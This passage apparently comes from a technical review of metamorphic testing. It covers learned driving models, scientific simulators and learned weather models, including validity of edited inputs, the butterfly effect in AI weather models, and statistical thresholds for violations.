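Six networks predicted speed and steering from the clips. Their predictions violated the relation being tested in 9% to 28% of the follow-ups, depending on the network and the region. For nine relations that human experts had written for earlier studies, the violation rate was 5% to 16%.

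However, automatic checks accepted only 41% of the follow-ups for Germany and 48% of those for California. Most of the others were rejected because the requested change had not shown up properly in the picture.

Liang and colleagues then showed 118 of the accepted pairs to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the predicted motion was reasonable. This is how the drivers' judgments compared with the relations:

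| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers confirmed about two thirds of the reported violations, close to the 62% that Terragni gives for language models. The relations also missed about two fifths of the cases that the drivers objected to. Overall agreement was 66%, compared with about 50% expected by chance with these proportions. The drivers' agreement with each other was only fair, so their judgments are not a very firm standard.

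One false alarm came from a snowy scene. The network kept its speed, which violated the relation, but the drivers thought the speed was safe. In one missed case, the network slowed for an added red light but did not stop. That satisfied the relation, which required only a lower speed.

People agree more readily about explicit rules. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) ran the open-source driving system Autoware in simulated scenarios and automatically counted broken traffic rules. The counts matched those of human assessors in most cases. These checks each cover a single run, and it is easier to settle whether a car crossed the centre line than whether it slowed down enough for snow.

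AutoMT also compares a real source clip with a generated follow-up, so a change in predicted speed may come from VISTA's rendering instead of the red light. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that rendering artefacts may have affected the results. A fairer source input would be a video that VISTA generated from the unedited image.

### Changing the words

A tester can avoid editing images by changing the instructions. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, tested two systems that follow written directions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They repeated each route with the same map, weather, traffic and random seed, and changed only the wording. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions:

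| System and routes | Original wording | Paraphrase | Typos and odd formatting | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, short routes | 70.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.2 |
| LMDrive, full routes | 35.6 | 40.8 | 45.1 | 28.5 |
| BEVDriver, short routes | 70.2 | 61.2 | 69.7 | 60.4 |
| BEVDriver, full routes | 48.9 | 43.3 | 42.8 | 31.3 |

LMDrive scored 15 points lower on the short routes when the directions were paraphrased. On the full routes, it drove better with typos in the directions than without them. This is also an inconsistency, because the typos should not have mattered, but a tester who looked only for lower scores would have missed it.

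The effect of typos also depended on how they were produced. The rewrites in the table came from fixed templates, and the noisy versions raised LMDrive's score on the full routes by 9.4 points. When a language model wrote the noisy versions instead, the score fell by 5.0 points. A result for one set of rewrites may therefore not apply to another set of the same kind.

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited that reasoning in four models without changing the camera images. Replacing a nudge left with a nudge right in the text should change the path, so here a path that stays the same is a violation.

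Any rewording might shift the path a little, so Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased the reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. For the model Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than the paraphrase did, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres from blanking the cameras. For another model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than the paraphrase, so ORION's written reasoning is a poor guide to what determined its path.

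### How a follow-up input can be invalid

Many generated scenes look wrong. Drivers in the AutoMT study gave the follow-up videos an average of 3.6 out of 5 for realism. In one video, the editor had removed some trees to make room for pedestrians. But a scene can be unusual without being invalid. One driver objected that pedestrians rarely appear on the sort of road shown, but they sometimes do, and a car has to cope with them.

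Removing objects takes as much care as adding them. Manalu and colleagues also deleted objects cited in the models' explanations of their actions. Five people rated three editing tools, and the best averaged 4.6 out of 5, against 3.4 and 3.7 for the others. Its main advantage was that it also removed shadows and reflections. The researchers still had to check the results and reject some, such as scenes where the tool had removed a car but left the red glow of its tail lights.

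A realistic follow-up is still invalid if the correct answer changes in a way the relation does not allow for. In ICR-Drive, the vague version of "make a left turn" is "Make a turn up ahead". Hamid and colleagues class this as preserving the goal, but it omits the direction of the turn. BEVDriver's largest drop on the full routes, nearly 18 points, came from this kind of rewrite, so it is weak evidence of a fault.

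Some relations apply only to certain source inputs. One of the AutoMT relations requires a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, but a car already driving at 40 km/h has no reason to. Liang and colleagues therefore use only clips in which the car is exceeding the limit.

The tester can also forget part of the change. In a simulated drone test, researchers rotated every object in the scene but not the sun. In some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. The relation did not strictly apply, because the lighting had changed. The failure still exposed a real weakness in the drone's vision system, so false alarms are worth examining before discarding them.

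When the tester knows how the correct answer should change, the relation can specify that change. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) inserts objects into laser scans and expects the system to find everything it found before, plus the new object at its known position. This expected answer would be wrong if, for example, an inserted lorry hid a car behind it. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) moves the object a robot arm must reach. The arm's path must then change by at least α and at most β times the distance the object moved. These limits detect both a failure to respond to the move and an excessive response.

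Finally, a follow-up input can lie outside the conditions the system was built for. One AutoMT test replaced the weather with a dust storm. A network that doesn't slow down in a dust storm has made a mistake, but the mistake matters little if the car will never drive in one.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) tries to keep its simulated tests realistic by measuring how far they are from scenarios the system has recently met. But it measures the source and the follow-up separately and uses the smaller distance. A source copied from one of those recent scenarios has a distance of zero, so the pair passes the realism check however strange the follow-up is. Using the larger distance would prevent this, but it would also rule out some rare but possible scenarios.

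### What automatic validity checks achieve

The best evidence on automatic checks comes from image classifiers. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five tools that alter images until a classifier gets them wrong, so every image in their study was a reported failure. They asked 220 people what the images showed. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella excluded those on which the two disagreed about validity.

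They also tried two automatic checks. Both use a network trained to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images. If the network reconstructs a new image badly, the check rejects the image as unlike the training data.

Overall, the checks accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. But they don't test whether the correct label is still the same, and it often wasn't. These are the results for photographs of house numbers, using the more accurate of the two checks. The last column is the share of valid images that still showed the original digit:

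| Tool | Valid according to the automatic check | Valid according to people | Original digit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 1% | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad made convincing house-number images, but on average only 38% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. If it turns a 5 into a clear 1 and the classifier answers "1", the classifier is right and the reported failure is a false alarm.

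The checks were also sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. DeepJanus draws its house numbers in black and white, so the check rejected nearly all of them, though people could read most. With photographs of everyday objects, both checks accepted every image, though people judged 40% of Sinvad's invalid. Riccio and Tonella suggest that the checking network had learned so many small visual features from these photographs that it could reconstruct almost any image, even a meaningless jumble.

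The samples were small, with 100 images per tool for digits and 20 for everyday objects, and each set started from a single class. The percentages may not apply to driving, but the distinction between whether an altered image is valid and whether its answer is unchanged does.

### Altered histories for world models

World models add a further difficulty, because many of them use several past frames and the actions taken between them. The altered frames have to be consistent with each other and with the actions.

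Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the model sees the last four frames, taken a tenth of a second apart. A tester wants to add a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead of the car in the latest frame. The pedestrian should be 23 metres away in the first frame, then 22, 21 and 20, and so should appear 15% taller in the last frame than in the first. If the tester pastes the same figure into all four frames, the pedestrian appears to be running ahead of the car at 10 m/s, about as fast as an Olympic sprinter. A correct model should predict that the gap stays the same, but a tester who expected it to close would wrongly report a violation.

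Something similar happened in the AutoMT study, where Liang and colleagues attributed the blur in some of their videos to motion that did not fit the earlier frames. They explain that driving world models have too little information about how a newly inserted object is likely to move. The study used VISTA only as a tool, but anyone testing VISTA itself with edited frames would face the same problem.

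The car's past actions can also reveal that the input was altered. When Manalu and colleagues removed an object from the camera images, they kept the car's recorded motion. If the car had been braking for a lorry that was then removed, the edited history shows it braking for no visible reason. A model that has learned how people drive might reasonably infer a hidden hazard and predict more braking, so an unchanged prediction is not clear evidence of a fault.

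The easiest solution is to keep the history unchanged and change only the future actions, as Wang and colleagues did in their identity, inverse and composition tests. Mirroring also works if the tester mirrors every frame and every action, though the earlier warnings about traffic rules still apply.

Relations about adding, removing or recolouring an object require a new history. With a simulator, the tester can make the change before the first frame, replay the actions and render everything again. Replaying the actions also captures indirect effects. For example, if the tester doubles the mass of a cup that the robot has already pushed, the cup must have moved differently in the earlier frames.

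Without a simulator, the tester has to edit recorded video and needs a control, much like the paraphrases Manalu and colleagues used for text. One option is to erase and repaint a patch of empty road with the same editing tool. If this changes the model's prediction about as much as removing a car does, the editing itself may have caused both changes.

People or programs that check the edited history should see the whole clip together with the actions. In the pasted-pedestrian example, each of the four frames could pass as a real photograph, and a checker can find the mistake only by comparing the frames with the car's speed.

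## What do tests of scientific simulators and learned weather models show?

Scientific simulators avoid many of the problems with altered photographs. Their inputs are numbers, so a tester can change one temperature by exactly one degree without changing anything else. Like world models, they predict states that nobody has measured, such as the heat inside a metal plate or the weather next week. Scientists can derive relations for these simulators from theory, though the theory sometimes holds in fewer cases than the tester expects.

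### A heated plate

Chen, Feng and Tse (2002), in *Metamorphic Testing of Programs on Partial Differential Equations*, tested a program that computes the temperature across a square plate whose edges stay at fixed temperatures. Once the heat has settled, the temperature T satisfies Laplace's equation,

∂²T/∂x² + ∂²T/∂y² = 0.

The program lays a grid over the plate and adjusts the temperatures in rounds until no point changes by more than a small amount. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer because the error is roughly proportional to the square of the grid spacing.

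Suppose a coarse, a medium and a fine grid give temperatures A, B and C at the same point. If each refinement gives an answer at least as close to the truth as the one before, A cannot lie strictly between B and C. If B < A < C, then A is closer to the truth than C is when the truth is at or below A, and closer than B is when the truth is above A. In both cases the coarse grid is more accurate than a finer one, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works if C < A < B.

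The researchers planted a fault by changing one variable name in the line that measures the largest change between rounds. The faulty program could reset this number to zero and stop too early. On the two coarsest grids it happened to stop at the right moment, so its output matched the correct program's. It also passed tests with equal or symmetrical edges, probably because stopping early affects both halves of a symmetrical plate equally.

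The three-grid relation exposed the fault at four of the nine points the researchers checked. At the centre, the third, fourth and fifth grids gave 189.93, 189.95 and 188.66 degrees, so the coarsest grid's value fell between the other two, which violated the relation. The researchers had planted the fault, so they knew the violation was genuine. Symmetry provides another check, because turning the plate through four quarter turns and adding the solutions gives a plate with four equal edges. The true temperature at the centre is therefore the average of the original edge temperatures. Here that is 190 degrees, so the finest grid was off by 0.7%.

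The same results could be used to test a stricter relation. If the error shrinks with the square of the spacing, each halving of the spacing should change the answer by about a quarter as much as the previous halving did. A tester who compared the sizes of the changes would have detected the fault at all nine points, because at each one the last change was larger than the one before it.

The three-grid relation also needs a tolerance. Because of symmetry, even the coarsest grid gives the exact answer at the centre of this plate, so rounding errors alone could make a correct program violate the relation there.

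### An ocean without edges

Ocean models also have symmetries. In *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application*, Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2020) used a program that calculates surface currents from the slope of the sea surface and averages their kinetic energy. The map's left edge joins its right edge, and its top joins its bottom. Flipping the sign of the sea level reverses every current and sliding the map sideways moves them all, but neither change should affect the average energy.

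They supply two versions of the program, one of which ignores the wrap-around. Sliding the map can expose this fault, because the faulty version calculates a steep slope correctly in the middle of the map but gets it wrong when the slope lies across the join. Flipping the sign doesn't expose it, because the energy depends on squared speeds and the faulty version makes the same mistake both times. The researchers knew about the fault in advance, so the example shows how the relation works but not how often it finds unknown bugs.

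They also propose an automatic search for changes to the input that leave the program's output the same. If the program has a fault, the search may find relations that hold only because of it. Another approach predicts relations from the structure of the code. In *A Replication Study on Predicting Metamorphic Relations at Unit Testing Level*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2022) confirmed that a classifier could do this for Java, but its performance dropped significantly on equivalent Python and C++ programs until they retrained it. The method therefore depended partly on how programmers had written the code, although the correct relations depend only on what the code should compute.

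### Using runs that already exist

Many simulators are too slow for thousands of paired runs. Covasim, an epidemic simulator that informed COVID-19 policy in several countries, has 64 inputs and can take hours to run. Its results also vary with the random seed. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* describes how to check relations using existing runs made for other purposes.

The difficulty is that nobody designed those runs as pairs. Suppose that researchers mostly simulated a new vaccine in large cities. The runs with the vaccine would show more infections, simply because the cities were larger. City size is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the choice of vaccine and the number of infections. A causal graph shows the tester which variables can mislead in this way. The tester then compares runs with and without the vaccine at each city size z, and averages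 the differences:

effect = Σ P(z) × (E[infections | vaccine, z] − E[infections | no vaccine, z]).

As with paired runs, the tester compares this effect with the arrows in the graph, and can also check whether it has the expected sign or size. If there are too few runs at each city size, the tester can use a regression to estimate the effect. The graph must include every common cause, which is easier to achieve for software than for medicine because a program's inputs are usually recorded.

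The most detailed case study concerns a program that scatters straight lines at random over a window and counts the polygons they form. An earlier study stated that doubling the intensity I, which controls the number of lines, should quadruple the number of polygons per unit area, and that the size of the window should not affect this density. The researchers tested both relations on the same 1,000 random runs, a fifth of the data that the conventional method used.

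Both relations failed for small windows. In conventional tests with a window of side 1, raising I from 1 to 2 multiplied the polygon density by only 2.59. In the regression, widening the window from 1 to 2 lowered the density by 7.4 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 13.9). The researchers attributed the failures to the relations, because a small window contains too few lines.

A short calculation supports them. Each line through the window adds one polygon, and each crossing inside the window adds another. A square window of side W contains 4IW lines and πI²W² crossings on average, so the expected number of polygons per unit area is

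πI² + 4I/W + 1/W².

Only the first term quadruples when I doubles. With W = 1, the correct ratio between I = 2 and I = 1 is 2.65, close to the measured 2.59. With W = 10, the correct ratio is 3.77, and the measured ratio was 3.83. The program was correct, and the violations were false alarms because the relations hold only in very large windows.

Reusing old runs made the results less accurate. The regression gave a ratio of 2.83 between I = 2 and I = 1, which is lower than the conventional result for nine of the ten window sizes. A tester could easily mistake a badly fitting regression for a fault in the program. In another case study, on the electrical activity of a heart cell, a simple regression led to the same conclusions as an earlier analysis with a more elaborate statistical method.

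### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

Pangu-Weather is a neural network that learned to forecast from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It takes the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure around the world and predicts their values up to 24 hours later. Longer forecasts are rollouts, in which the model's predictions become its next inputs. It is much like a world model without actions, but a tester can still alter the starting state.

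Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, started from the average atmosphere for a season, x̄, and added a disturbance in one region. Left alone, the model N would gradually change even the average atmosphere. They subtracted that drift at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − (N(x̄) − x̄).

Without a disturbance, the atmosphere now stays at x̄ by construction, so any later change must come from the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training ruled this out.

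The effects spread outwards much as theory predicts. One test began with the air at rest and an area of low pressure at a height with about half the atmosphere's mass below it. In the real atmosphere, air starts to flow into the low, and the Earth's rotation turns the wind until it circles the low. After an hour, the model's wind blew inwards at about 5 m/s. After three hours it had reached 10 m/s and begun to turn, and after six it ran nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. In a repeat of the test at the equator, where the rotation has little effect, the wind turned more slowly.

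In another test, weak lows over the tropical Atlantic faded, while those deeper than about 5 hPa (roughly 0.5% of normal air pressure) grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, a low that had intensified in the earlier run decayed instead. Tests with steady tropical heating and with a winter storm also produced familiar patterns.

This is good evidence that the model had learned some general dynamics, because the starting states were smoother than any in its training data. However, Hakim and Masanam compared the results with published theory and observations, without running a physics-based model from the same starting states. The agreement is mostly in the shape and timing of the response, so a model that made every hurricane a third too strong could have passed.

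The researchers also found that Pangu-Weather violates composition. The model consists of four separate networks, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. One 24-hour step should give the same forecast as four 6-hour steps, but the predictions jumped when the researchers switched between networks.

### Why two correct forecasts drift apart

Composition tests become harder over longer periods because weather is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences grow roughly exponentially until the two forecasts have nothing in common. If a difference starts at δ and doubles every D days, it reaches a tolerance Δ after

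t = D × log₂(Δ/δ) days.

Suppose two programs solve the same equations correctly but add up their numbers in a different order. Single-precision numbers near 300 kelvin are about 0.00003 kelvin apart, so the programs' temperatures may soon differ by that much. If differences double every day, which is about right for large weather systems, the forecasts will differ by about 1 kelvin after 15 days. A tester who required the 30-day forecasts to match would report a violation even though both programs are correct. A mirror test or an out-and-back test has the same problem if the follow-up run involves different rounding.

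The tester can stop the rollout while the expected difference is still well below the tolerance. For longer rollouts, the relation has to use a statistic that stays stable despite chaos, such as the average temperature over many years or the rate at which small differences grow.

Growth rates also distinguish ordinary chaos from what meteorologists call the butterfly effect. With ordinary chaos, the formula above implies that each tenfold cut in the starting error extends the forecast by the same amount, 3.3 days if errors double daily, so precise enough measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. In physics-based weather models, very small errors grow much faster than larger ones because they quickly alter individual storm clouds. Each further tenfold cut in the starting error therefore adds less time than the one before, and the total forecast length approaches a limit of about two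 weeks.

This gives a relation that can be tested without a record of the actual weather. The tester runs a model from slightly different starting states, repeats the experiment with smaller differences, and checks that the smaller differences grow faster.

### Tiny errors in learned weather models

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that Pangu-Weather fails this test. Tiny starting errors grew far too slowly, which wrongly implied that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. When the starting errors were as large as those in today's forecasts, the model behaved roughly like a physics-based one.

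In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig reduced the uncertainty in the starting data to a thousandth of its usual size and ran five forecasts with each model. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics-based model, at several resolutions. At the finest resolution, the variance between ICON's forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Selz and Craig repeated the test on newer models in 2026.

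Some of the learned models also showed faster early growth, but this often depended on the processor type. Graphics processors (GPUs) use less precise arithmetic for these models than ordinary processors (CPUs) do.

| Model | Fast early growth on a GPU | On a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | None | No difference |
| Aurora | None | Not run |
| FourCastNet | Weak | None |
| NeuralGCM | Yes | None |
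| GraphCast | Yes, the closest to ICON | Yes, but with about a fifth of the spread |
| GenCast | Weak | Not run |

The early growth in the learned models was numerical noise. In ICON, the differences first appeared where it was raining, while in these models they were spread fairly evenly over the map. The noise also stopped growing at small scales when it was still at least ten times too weak. GraphCast implied a limit of predictability of about 15 days, close to ICON's 12 to 13, so it would have looked nearly right if Selz and Craig had checked only that limit or the growth rate. They checked six properties of the growth, including its location, its scale and the kind of wind that drives it, and no learned model matched ICON on all six.

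All the main experiments start from one date in June 2021, though the forecasts cover the whole globe and many kinds of weather. A larger concern is that ICON may not be the right standard. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes the two-week limit. It reports accurate forecasts for at least 33 days when the starting data are adjusted after the event so that a learned model best reproduces what happened. However, the adjustments relied on GraphCast, and the same starting data improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts less. Some of the adjustment therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

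Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared a physics-based ensemble with four learned weather models that produce a range of forecasts, using 50 forecasts from each. In all four models, the differences between forecasts shifted to larger scales over time, as they should. The models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of differences at small scales, but only one gave a real test of this. At a scale of about 400 km, three models began with as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread had already stopped growing. The fourth, an ensemble version of NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth of that spread and never caught up.

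For now, the missing butterfly effect probably makes little difference to ordinary forecasts. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* explains that measurement errors still outweigh it. Selz and Craig agree, but warn that it could matter in rarer conditions, such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent.

### Errors in code and errors in what a model has learned

A tester who finds a violation in the heated-plate program can look for the line that caused it, and correcting one variable name repairs the program on every grid. Pangu-Weather has no such line to correct because its behaviour depends on hundreds of millions of learned numbers, which training adjusted only to make its predictions match recorded weather.

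Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to those records, which leave out small, fast processes such as individual clouds. To test this, they trained networks of the same design on data of varying completeness from a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, had no butterfly effect. With complete training data, small initial differences grew rapidly at first, much as they do in the true equations, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

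Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its 24-hour network produced useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but small errors grew slowly. Small errors grew rapidly in the 1-hour network, whose forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the 1-hour network also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and errors did not always grow fastest where it was raining. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this rapid growth is the true butterfly effect.

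Selz and Craig also blame the training data, for a different reason. They point out that the recorded starting states contain errors about a thousand times larger than those in their test, so a well-trained network should learn to give similar forecasts from nearly identical states. The simplified system had no measurement errors, yet the butterfly effect disappeared when fast variables were missing. Missing detail is therefore enough to cause the problem, although measurement errors may add to it in real weather models.

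Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. A network trained on ordinary weather records gave useful predictions up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead. Predicting the past should be nearly impossible over long periods, because friction and mixing destroy information. When heat spreads through a plate, for example, many different starting patterns end up looking almost the same. Running the physical equations backwards magnifies tiny errors until the calculation breaks down.

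Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this result to the network having learned the average behaviour of the large weather systems in its data, which are more nearly reversible than the full atmosphere. That is a better explanation than the one a tester might reach, that the network has learned the wrong physics. In the simplified system, networks trained on complete data failed to predict the past, as the equations require.

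For the heated plate, the equation determines what the program should output. For a learned model, the tester has to choose whether to judge it by its fidelity to the full physical system or by its accuracy on the variables it predicts. Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network does badly on fidelity but well on accuracy. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that disagreement with a numerical model does not by itself make a learned model wrong.

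Moving the altered input from one kind of model to the other can make a disagreement more informative. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) sets out such a test for storms. The researchers find the disturbance that grows fastest in FuXi, a learned model, and put it into WRF, a physics-based one. If FuXi has learned realistic storm dynamics, the disturbance should grow quickly in both.

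### Relations that survive a long rollout

A tester can change the conditions in a climate model and compare averages, even though climate models run for decades and aren't expected to predict the weather on a particular day. For *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), researchers made the sea surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer in several learned climate models and averaged the response over 46 years of simulation. In a physically realistic response, the air just above the sea warms by about as much as the water, and the air over land warms more.

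NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM followed this pattern fairly closely. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen did not show the extra warming over land, and three other models warmed too little over the ocean. The models' results differed much more with warmer seas than with sea temperatures from the recorded past. Checking them only against the past would have hidden most of these differences.

A weather model can match the atmosphere's averages and still get the process behind them wrong. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues measured how much kinetic energy each model had at different scales. The learned models FourCastNet 3, GenCast and AIFS-ENS had realistic amounts, but they did not reproduce the real atmosphere's net transfer of energy from smaller to larger scales. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM did reproduce it, perhaps because it computes large-scale motion with ordinary physical equations. It had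 too little energy at the smaller scales, so a tester who checked only the amounts would have ranked it below the others.

A tester can also correct part of a rollout that has gone wrong. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes 60-day forecasts with four learned models. Partway through, the researchers replaced one field, such as temperature or wind, with perfect data and checked whether the model's predictions of other fields improved. Those predictions should improve where the fields are closely linked, as wind and pressure are away from the equator.

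Near the equator that link is weaker, and for decades scientists assumed that such corrections mostly failed there. Aurora and Prithvi WxC, two models trained on a wide range of data, improved even in the tropics. The researchers take this as confirming a 1969 prediction that corrections would work there. The confirmation is rather weak, because the experiment also uses the theory to judge the models that test it. Running the same corrections in a physics-based model would help separate the test of the theory from the test of the models.

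## How large must a difference be before it counts?

Two correct weather programs can disagree by a degree after two weeks because they round numbers differently. Learned world models add randomness, and tests on generated video rely on measurement programs that make mistakes. A tester therefore needs to know how large a difference to expect from a correct model before calling a difference a violation.

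### Where the differences come from

Suppose a video model predicts where a cup will stop after a push. A tester mirrors the scene and the push, runs the model again, and uses a vision program to find the cup in both videos. After the tester mirrors the second position back, the two positions are 38 cm apart. A fault in the model could explain this, but so could three other things:

- Random sampling: many video models start from random noise, so two runs on the same input give different videos.
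- Rounding: tiny rounding differences can grow over a long rollout, as they do in the weather programs.
- Measurement: the vision program may put the cup in the wrong place.

Running the source input again with new noise shows how much sampling changes the output. To isolate the effect of rounding, the tester can keep the noise the same and change the hardware. Two runs with the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its noise, can still differ. Rehman and Izurieta (2025) point out in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* that parallel calculations on graphics processors can vary, and that some functions in the software library PyTorch have no repeatable version.

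Measuring the vision program's error requires videos in which the true position is known. For WMEval, Hu and colleagues compared their programs' measurements with the states Unity had recorded, and judged the errors small enough for the comparisons they make. Their ranking of models on controllability also stayed the same for all ten ways of choosing three of the five generated videos. Those selections overlap heavily, so this check mainly rules out a ranking that depends on one or two odd videos.

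Repeating the source run does not reveal a measurement error that is the same in every run. Suppose the vision program always places the cup 5 cm too far left. It measures a cup 1 m to the right of the centre line as 0.95 m to the right, and the mirrored cup, 1 m to the left, as 1.05 m to the left. Mirroring the second position back leaves a gap of 10 cm between the two measurements, although the model is correct. The tester can solve this problem by mirroring the whole video back before measuring it. For a relation that changes the lighting, the tester would have to check the vision program under both kinds of light.

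### Why pixel and latent distances mislead

Comparing pixels avoids the vision program, but a larger movement can produce a smaller pixel error. For example, a white picket fence might have pickets and dark gaps that are each 10 pixels wide. If the view shifts by 10 pixels, every pixel of the fence changes from light to dark or from dark to light. If it shifts by 20 pixels, the fence matches the original image again.

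Pixel distance also gives too little weight to small objects. A pedestrian who fills 1,000 pixels of a 640 × 480 image takes up 0.3% of it. If the pedestrian vanishes and those pixels change by half the full brightness range, the mean squared error is 0.0008. Brightening the whole image by 5% of the range gives an error of 0.0025, about three times as much.

Latent distance depends on how the model happens to store information. Suppose one number in the latent state represents the cup's position and another the room's brightness. A second model could store brightness on a scale a hundred times larger and still make the same predictions. In that model, a flickering lamp might produce a larger latent distance than moving the cup across the table.

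Wang and colleagues trained their models on latent distances but did not assume that these equal distances in the world. A tester who has only latent states can partly calibrate latent distance, at least in similar scenes, by encoding real images in which the cup has moved by 1, 5 and 20 cm and measuring the latent distance for each movement.

### Comparing with repeated runs

Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer introduced statistical metamorphic testing in 2007 for programs with random outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation* (Yoo, 2010) describes how the tester runs the program many times each on the source input and the follow-up input, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the two sets of outputs have the same average.

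A path or a video has no single number to average, so the tester can measure distances between runs instead. The distance between a source run and a follow-up run reflects randomness as well as any fault, so the tester compares it with the distance between two source runs, which reflects only randomness. Distances are never negative, so random differences don't cancel out, and even a correct model has an average distance above zero.

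Suppose the tester collects thirty independent pairs of each kind:

| Pairs compared | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Source and follow-up | 0.38 m | 0.10 m |
| Source and source | 0.30 m | 0.10 m |

The gap between the means is 0.08 m. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the tester repeated the whole experiment, is

√(0.10²/30 + 0.10²/30) = 0.026 m.

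The gap is therefore 3.1 standard errors. If the two kinds of pair really had the same average distance, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in 1,000. That probability, the p-value, is below the usual limits of 5% and 1%.

The calculation requires independent pairs, so each run can appear in only one pair, and the sixty pairs take 120 runs. Five runs can form ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so treating the pairs as ten independent measurements would make the standard error too small.

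The 8 cm gap is not the distance by which the cup has moved. For two independent runs, the average squared distance is

V₁ + V₂ + δ²,

where V₁ and V₂ measure the random scatter of each kind of run and δ is the distance between their average positions. The average of a squared quantity is its mean squared plus its standard deviation squared, which gives 0.100 for the source pairs and 0.154 for the mixed pairs. If both kinds of run have the same scatter, δ² is 0.054 and δ is about 23 cm. But the average position may not have moved at all, and the follow-up runs may simply be more scattered. Comparing follow-up runs with each other would distinguish the two explanations.

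Distances are also insensitive to small shifts. With this much scatter, moving the average position by 10 cm would raise the average distance by less than 2 cm, too little to detect with thirty pairs. When the output is a position, comparing the average positions directly works better. With the same 120 runs and equal scatter in both directions, a 10 cm shift would be about three standard errors.

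### How well do statistical tests find faults?

The number of faults a statistical test catches depends heavily on which statistic it uses. In *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (2007), Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues planted faults in a program that turns evenly distributed random numbers into numbers that follow a bell curve. They compared its outputs with known values instead of follow-up outputs, but the statistics are much the same. With samples of 1,000, testing the mean caught 111 faults and testing the variance caught 150. Testing both caught 194, close to the 208 caught by comparing individual outputs exactly.

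The same approach did worse on a program that scatters random lines. It caught at most 66 faults, while fixing the random seed and comparing outputs exactly caught 139. The researchers blame this on reducing each complicated pattern to four summary numbers. Reducing a generated video to one final position could miss faults for the same reason.

Guderlei and colleagues repeated each test 501 times and took the majority verdict so that wrong decisions would be very rare. They estimate that a stable result needs at least 250,000 runs of the program. At ten seconds per run, a video model would take about 29 days to complete that many on one machine.

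Yoo used far fewer runs to test a program that picks software features to fit a budget. Shuffling the list of features should not affect how good the selection is. Yoo ran each version of the program 30 times on the original list and 30 times on a shuffled one, then compared the scores with a rank-sum test, which does not assume that they follow a bell curve. The method caught 24 to 50 of the 86 versions with real faults, depending on the budget and the list. A time limit caught 22 of these because they ran forever, so the statistical comparison caught only 2 to 28 of the other 64.

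Yoo also reports false alarms, which made up less than 5% of all the versions tested. But only ten versions were harmless, and in one setting the test flagged four of them. Over all nine settings, it flagged harmless versions 11 times out of 90, or 12%, while a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would average between four and five. This is weak evidence that the test was badly calibrated, because the same ten versions recur in every setting, but the "less than 5%" figure understates how often the test flagged harmless versions.

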